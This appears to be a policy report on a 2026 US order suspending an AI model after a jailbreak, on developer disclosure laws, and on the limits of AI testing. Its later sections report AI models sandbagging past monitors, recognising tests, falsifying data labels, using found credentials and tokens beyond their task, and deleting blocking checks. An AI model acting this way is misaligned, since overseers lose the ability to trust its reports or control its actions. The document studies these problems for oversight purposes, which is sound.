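In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce made a precautionary decision about a model that was already on sale. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

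The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. It says nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would get past the safeguards and unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times without any objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another told Reuters that the government had approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

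But the two sides already distrusted each other, and not only because of the Pentagon contract. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

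Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

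Accounts of the Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Decoder reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order that evening. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks said Amodei refused and denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

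At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

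According to Reuters, Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He gave Anthropic no specifics. Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company also says it reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Just Security points out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. The public could read the letter only after Bloomberg printed it on 16 June.

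### What the jailbreak was evidence of

Anthropic accepted that Amazon had got past a safeguard but disputed that this mattered much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work on other models and that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including some of its own much older models.

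The company ran these tests itself, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position.

If Anthropic was right, an attacker could have used another model, so the order prevented almost no loss from this jailbreak. *L* would then be close to zero, and the restriction would not be justified even if somebody were certain to misuse the technique.

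A better argument for the government would have been that the jailbreak was a symptom of weak safeguards. If one team could get past them within days, another might reach the full abilities of Mythos, which weaker models lack. Preventing that would avoid a large loss, so the case for acting would depend on how much a narrow jailbreak raises the probability of a broad one. It probably raises it only a little. Anthropic had said at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely, and researchers find them in every developer's models, whether well or badly protected, so finding one is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are poor.

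Officials may have known more than they told the company. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a concern that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but its sources for this are anonymous. The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards. The earlier quarrel over foreign partners is a better explanation, and it fits Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military users.

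Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the order. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) also asked whether other available models had the same capability and what would lead the department to lift the order. These questions concern *p*, *L* and which evidence could change the decision.

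Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, later gave a House committee a partial answer. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

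### What changed before the order was lifted

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to some American users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts this group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

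By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick said the company had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity.

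Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, the evidence gathered during the 18 days suggests that the order added little protection. The government did gain promises of earlier access and faster warnings, but it might have got some of them without switching anything off, since Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the order.

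Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion is close to the loss avoided in the threshold rule. With an agreed scale, officials and the company could at least have argued from the same criteria on 12 June.

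The order was reversible, which counts in its favour, but lifting it did not undo all its effects. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access without warning. FutureSearch, a forecaster, estimated that lifting the order would undo roughly half to three-quarters of the damage to the pessimistic end of its financial forecasts for Anthropic, though this estimate is based on a model, not measured losses.

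The arrangement that replaced the order resembles a conditional licence with vague conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick also set no criteria for restoring the controls and offered no hearing or appeal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic is complying or whether the government would be justified in acting again.

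### The criticism of "presidential regulation"

The order is an example of what two law professors, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), had already named "presidential regulation" in their paper of that title. In this practice, presidents regulate the economy directly through their foreign affairs, national security and emergency powers, where courts defer to them most. Meyer and Sitaraman call the results less transparent, less accountable and less stable than legislation or ordinary administrative law. Presidents of both parties do it, and *Presidential Regulation* includes President Biden's rules for AI developers among its examples. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, apply the term to the Fable order and to the White House's reported pressure on OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model.

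The charge of secrecy is easy to support because the government made policy in a private letter to one company. Accountability is weak partly because the legal basis is uncertain. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights or code, and that the export bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

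The instability had begun earlier. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) recalls that a Biden-era executive order had required developers to give the government their safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. President Trump scrapped that requirement, as a president can do alone with a predecessor's executive order, and officials lost a routine source of the evidence they needed in June 2026.

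Critics also worry about how other companies and countries will respond. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who expect developers to delay new models if they cannot tell when an order might come. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undermines safety and governance worldwide. Allied governments had been using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate who warned that a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight".

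Acting quickly on a report may also affect what companies report later. Amazon found a flaw and told the developer and the government, which is what a safety regime should encourage. But if such a report can get a product pulled from the market within a day or two, a company that invests in the developer or depends on its models has a reason not to report the next flaw, and a competitor has a reason to exaggerate it.

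Defenders of the order can argue that Congress had given officials no better tool, and that a serious cyberattack might have come long before a new law. Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if "you describe your product as a munition", a government eventually believes you. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit their models if they ignore the voluntary arrangement for sharing them before release. That threat may make the arrangement work, though it also makes sharing much less voluntary.

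The need for speed justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but not withholding the reasons afterwards. Lutnick could have sent the same order that evening with a written account of the evidence, a date on which the order would lapse unless renewed, and a description of what finding would end it sooner. Anthropic would then have known on the first night which tests were worth running.

Commerce has since shown that it can regulate through published rules. In November 2026 the same bureau issued a general rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule takes effect when the government formally publishes it, and companies then have 60 days to comment. It covers chips, not models, and officials presumably took far longer than a day to write it, but every affected company can read the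 same text.

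## What developers and public bodies disclose

Much of what the public knows about the jailbreak tests on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which ran many of them and wrote the posts describing them. Disclosure gives officials visibility, but the party with the most to gain from a good impression usually chooses what to disclose and how to describe it.

Small changes of wording can alter what a developer promises in a disclosure. In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company soon reworded a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to cover only "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the narrower wording matched its original promise, and the log at least lets readers see the edit.

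A later and more troubling change concerns the threshold for risk from biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the card for that model describes the new threshold as a clarification, although Anthropic's own policy calls it a revision. By his account, a model used to reach the threshold if it could significantly help people seeking such weapons, and now does so only if it could substitute for scarce human experts. An official who reads that a model is below the threshold therefore learns less than she would have under the old one.

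### One system card, claim by claim

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model contains some claims outsiders can check, some only Anthropic can check, and at least one nobody can check yet.

Outsiders can check the claim that Opus 5 is better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at programming, operating a computer and long office tasks. Anyone who pays for access to both models can give them the same work. Outsiders can also test the claim that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, though the answer will depend on which abilities they include and how they weight each one.

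Such checks are useful because developers sometimes get their own figures wrong. Nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's results on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations for testing models, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

Anthropic also writes that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Alignment means, roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Outsiders can run their own alignment tests on the public model. But unless Anthropic gives them more access, they cannot find out how many tests the company ran, which results it considered concerning, or whether it tested exactly the version it released.

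The same problem affects OpenAI's admission, reported in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. An outsider would need the raw reasoning text to measure the decline, but OpenAI has generally shown its users only summaries, so readers have to take OpenAI's word for its size.

Nobody can yet check Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5 poses "very low alignment risk". The company uses this judgement in assessing Opus 5, which it considers no more capable overall than Fable 5 and no more worrying in its behaviour. This is reasonable, but the conclusion about Opus 5 can be no firmer than the assessment of Fable 5. That assessment is partly an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property, here a dangerous aim. No test covers every situation in which the model will be used, and researchers have no accepted method for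 reading a model's aims from its weights. Anthropic has far more evidence than anyone else, but it cannot verify the claim either.

The benefits official can check claims about ability most easily, but they describe the model, not the system her ministry would install. She also needs to check that a result applies to the version she is buying. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms with different safeguards.

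### What the law makes developers reveal

California, New York and the European Union have made some voluntary disclosures mandatory. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | What developers publish | What they give officials | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation |
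| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Their safety protocols | Registration details and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

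The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds and secure unreleased weights. They must review it every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

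SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. An agent that wrongly refused disability benefits to thousands of people would normally fall outside this definition, so the law gives the benefits official little help with the harms she is most likely to cause.

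Developers also keep much control over what they publish. They choose their own danger thresholds and can use an existing system card as the report on a new model. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. They send summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

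SB 53 bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, which distinguishes a report under the law from an ordinary company statement and gives officials some reason to believe it. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the state has to learn of a falsehood before it can act. Employees are most likely to know of one, and the law protects those who work on safety risks if they report a violation. The maximum penalty is small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large and a smaller share for bigger companies.

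Outsiders may not be able to tell which companies the law covers, because few developers disclose how much computation they used. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer meets them.

*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 announcement of SB 53's main disclosure duties, describes the approach behind them as "trust, but verify". SB 53 makes developers disclose more information that can be checked, but it lacks the outside checks that SB 1047 would have required. The disclosure duties may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that a federal order of December 2025 threatens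 the law by seeking a uniform national policy.

New York's law resembles California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. That office could make the disclosures more useful because its staff will be responsible for reading them.

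### The EU's duties and the Commission's powers

The EU requires more information than either state, but much of it goes to officials rather than the public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

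A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way of meeting these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office a full framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce that risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

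On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Under Article 91 of the Act it can demand documents and other information from a provider, and fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

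These powers could let officials verify disclosures, because an official who doubts a system card could have the model tested. That gives developers a reason to be accurate. But the Commission normally has to show that documents are insufficient or that there is a systemic risk to investigate, so the powers do not amount to routine inspection. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

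Outsiders cannot easily judge how the Commission has initially used its powers. It may begin with an informal dialogue before making a demand, and Article 91 does not require it to announce either. A lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that it has not asked for anything.

### How much developers disclose

Two academic projects count what companies make public. Rishi Bommasani helps to lead one and Stephen Casper the other, so the counts come from both sides of the dispute over evidence-based policy.

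*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

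The average had been 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes transparency as having declined in 2025. The comparison is weak evidence of a decline because Wan and colleagues rewrote the index, making 55 of the 100 indicators entirely new and leaving only nine unchanged. They deliberately made several harder to satisfy, so a company could have lost points without disclosing any less.

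Particular cases give better evidence of a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

The results for individual indicators are more useful to an official than the totals. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

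Companies disclosed less about risk. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, but only IBM did so in a way others could reproduce. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation they used in the final training run. Coverage under SB 53 depends on that figure.

The benefits ministry is buying an agent, and even less information is available about agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, demonstrations and companies' corrections, but did not test how the agents behaved. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields.

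No internal safety results were found for 25 agents, and outside testing was documented for only three. Only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one.

The business platforms that a ministry would be most likely to buy disclosed the least about safety, with 66% of safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Their makers tend to offer data-security certificates instead of tests of what the agent does. HubSpot, for instance, says that a security firm tried to break into its Breeze agents but gives neither the method nor the results. Vendors can also blame the division of labour, since a platform company cannot foresee every use its customers will make of an agent and the customers cannot inspect the model.

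The entries are based on public documents, so a company with a blank entry may still have done testing, and a filled entry does not prove that the testing was any good. Only four of the 30 companies sent the researchers substantive comments. If the ministry asks a vendor during procurement, it may get more than the researchers did, because it can withhold the contract.

### What public bodies disclose about their own AI

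Governments that ask developers for openness also run their own AI systems, and citizens affected by those systems depend on what the government discloses. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies explain what a tool does, why they use it, what data it needs, how staff oversee it and what risks it carries. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. Central government departments have had to use it since February 2024, though they can withhold details for reasons such as national security.

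Public bodies were slow to comply with the standard. In late 2024 the *Guardian* reported an independent count of at least 55 automated tools in use by public authorities, when the official register listed nine. *Use of AI in Government* (2025), by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, counted 33 records by January 2025. An earlier National Audit Office survey had found that 37% of 87 public bodies were using AI. Some of those uses would fall outside the standard, so the figures do not show exactly how many records were missing.

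An omission by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions closely resembles the benefits official's case. The department used a machine-learning system to pick out possibly fraudulent claims for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare payment. In an internal assessment, it found that the system selected people for investigation at significantly different rates according to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* reported it in December 2024. The department said that staff always made the final decision. Claimants would not have learned about the disparities from a register entry that gave only the system's name and purpose.

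US federal agencies have had to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress later put the requirement into law. The inventories leave out classified and national security uses, which include some of the most consequential ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282. Better record-keeping may explain part of the increase.

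The entries are not always reliable. In a December 2023 audit, GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five of the 20 had given complete information about each one. When auditors looked at the two cybersecurity uses that the Department of Homeland Security had listed, officials admitted that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them but did not confirm that they described AI. Outsiders should therefore be careful about relying on a department's account of what its systems do.

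### Whether disclosure supports trust

According to the findings in SB 53, public trust would "significantly benefit" from more information about frontier models. The best argument for this view is that disclosure lets people hold a company to what it has published. Once a developer has published a safety framework, an employee can see that managers are ignoring it, a journalist can compare this year's version with last year's, and a prosecutor can act on a false statement. The resulting trust is warranted if companies behave better because others might catch them, even if most citizens never read the framework.

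Disclosure by some companies can also make it harder for others to justify secrecy. Companies often cite security as a reason for saying little, but eight of the 13 in the transparency index described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues think companies can share this information with little or no loss of security. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that many of the other companies' omissions are choices. The comparison is limited because IBM sells mainly to businesses and was scored on a fairly small model, whose secrets may be worth less to a rival.

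O'Neill disputed the link between transparency and trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, long before these laws existed. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency removes secrecy without necessarily reducing deception. Transparency can produce more material than people can sort or assess, and it may make public statements less candid, because people write more cautiously when they expect everyone to read their words. In her view, readers need to be able to question what they are told and check where it came from.

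The evidence from AI supports much of her objection. A capability score that nobody can reproduce gives officials more information but doesn't help them decide whether to believe it. Her point about caution also applies, since Wan and colleagues observe that reporting risks may expose a company to lawsuits. SB 53's penalty for misleading statements could encourage honesty, but it could also lead lawyers to replace specific claims with vague ones that nobody can prove false.

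Defenders of disclosure can argue that experts will judge the material for the public. This is a good argument where experts can repeat the tests, as they can for many claims about what a system can do. It is weaker for alignment and internal risk, where outside experts read the same summary as everyone else. Relying on experts also means the public must decide which ones to believe.

O'Neill's objection is more about the kind of disclosure than the amount. The benefits official would learn more from the agent's error rate on each type of claim, the test cases behind that figure, and the exact version tested than from another hundred pages about the underlying model. With those details, her own staff could run the same cases and see whether they got the same result.

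## What testing an AI system can establish

If the ministry's staff run the vendor's test cases and get the same error rate, they will know that the vendor reported its test honestly. How much they can conclude about the agent itself depends on the claim they are testing. An afternoon of testing could settle whether the agent can read handwritten letters. Testing can only put an upper limit on how often the agent opens the wrong claimant's file, and it may give almost no evidence about whether the agent has a hidden aim of its own.

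### Showing that a capability is present

Seeing a system do something is enough to show that it can. If the agent correctly transcribes 50 handwritten letters that have never left the ministry's files, it can read handwriting, even if it later makes a mistake. The letters have to be new to the model because it might otherwise be repeating transcriptions from its training data. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) note that OpenAI disclosed that several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

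Similarly, one example of unwanted behaviour disproves a claim that it never happens. The benefits official wanted assurance that a sentence inside a claimant's letter could not redirect the agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in outside material. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A vendor building on Astra could therefore say that such attacks seldom work, but could not promise that they never will.

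Testers find more examples of misbehaviour by searching for them than by sampling at random. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this kind of "adversarial auditing" among the company's three approaches. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that auditing agents with large computing budgets caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. A search like this shows that a behaviour exists but not how common it is, because the auditors were looking for the worst cases.

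It is harder to draw conclusions when a model fails a test of ability than when it passes. The testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging. So a model that fails to help design a weapon in a test may still be able to help design one. The conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability is an absence claim, even though it comes from a test of capability.

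### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose the agent opens a wrong file with probability *p* in each case, and the ministry's engineers run *n* independent cases without seeing it happen. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The engineers can then ask how high *p* could be before a clean run would be surprising, which statisticians usually take to mean a chance below 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

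Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

When *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 0.3%. For a system that people use 10 million times a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, so testing alone can seldom satisfy a decision threshold set with a catastrophe in mind.

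Small samples miss rare behaviour more often than one might expect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of them. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. (A hundred runs were plenty for GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36.)

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Trials are not independent when the cases are too alike, because a thousand versions of one letter reveal little more than a few would. OpenAI planted tempting targets near some very hard hacking problems to see whether a model struggling with the problems would attack the targets. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports that the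 model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases", but the system card notes that the test involved only two planted services and that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. More runs against the same two services would have lowered the bound only for those services.

It is harder to make a test resemble real use. OpenAI's own automated hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against Astra about 0.2% of the time, far below Gray Swan's 8.5%, partly because Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts. Neither figure predicts what will happen to the ministry, since a fraudster would choose whichever attack worked best and keep using it. Tests are also often shorter than real work. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper which argues that single questions and refusal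 rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In July 2026, OpenAI similarly said of models that work for long periods that an evaluation should match the variety and length of their real tasks.

Developers can bring tests closer to real use by replaying past tasks. OpenAI tested its new model, Astra, on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra produce a new one, while another AI simulated the responses of Astra's tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, or 0.06%, compared with 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's 34 tasks, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real version from a pair, it wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6%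 of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

The monitor found no cases in the most severe category, misbehaviour that was part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.006%, or some 550 cases in every 10 million tasks. This estimate assumes that the monitor would have detected such a plan, although it relied largely on Astra's chain of thought.

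### Showing that a property is absent

A larger sample does not help if the model misbehaves only when nobody is testing it. In their paper on behavioural assurance, Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model which hides a property during evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it. Both are then equally likely to pass, so a pass should not change the official's estimate of the danger. This argument applies fully only to models that hide well. A model that concealed a harmful goal poorly would probably fail some tests, so a pass helps rule out models of that kind.

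They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent checkers cannot reproduce its evidence, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They think behavioural tests are enough for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, but not claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive.

One comparison of AI laws and guidelines measures the audit gap, the difference between the level of access that a law's accepted evidence assumes and the highest level that outside evaluators routinely get. It uses a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only put questions to the model and read the answers. The higher levels add company documents, then some view of the model's internal workings, then the full weights and training data, and finally the privileged access of a state body. The comparison rates each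 law or guideline green if evaluators have enough access, amber if carefully controlled access could close the gap, and red if evaluators would need access that none of them has at scale.

Of the 21 entries in their inventory, 16 are rated amber. Three are red: the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and the vetoed SB 1047. A United Nations resolution has no rating. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests with a questionnaire, is partly green, because it mostly covers properties that outsiders can retest, such as bias and robustness.

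The colour ratings are less reliable than they appear. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, yet its entry contains the mistake about civil penalties. The inventory also assumes the same level of access for SB 53 as for the EU's rules on the most capable models, but rates one red and the other amber. The difference seems to come from how the two researchers interpret SB 53. They write as though it required developers to show that a model has no hidden objectives, but it requires them to summarise their own assessments of catastrophic risk.

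They tested their result by changing the five most debatable amber ratings, and nearly every entry still had a gap for at least one kind of claim. This is unsurprising, because their argument about concealment applies to any law that relies on tests of behaviour. The argument is persuasive without the inventory, which mainly shows how many governments rely on such tests.

### Models that recognise tests

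Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco use the case to warn that an AI model could also behave differently when tested, even if nobody instructed it to. They overstate how fast this could happen when they describe models learning from a test while taking it. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test and change when the developer trains it further.

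A model needs evaluation awareness to behave this way. Most researchers look for it by reading the chain of thought and counting the cases in which the model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic also examines the model's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading these states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made.

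| Model | Setting | Where researchers looked | Share showing awareness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | Chain of thought | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the maximum reasoning setting | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | Chain of thought | 9.6% | OpenAI |
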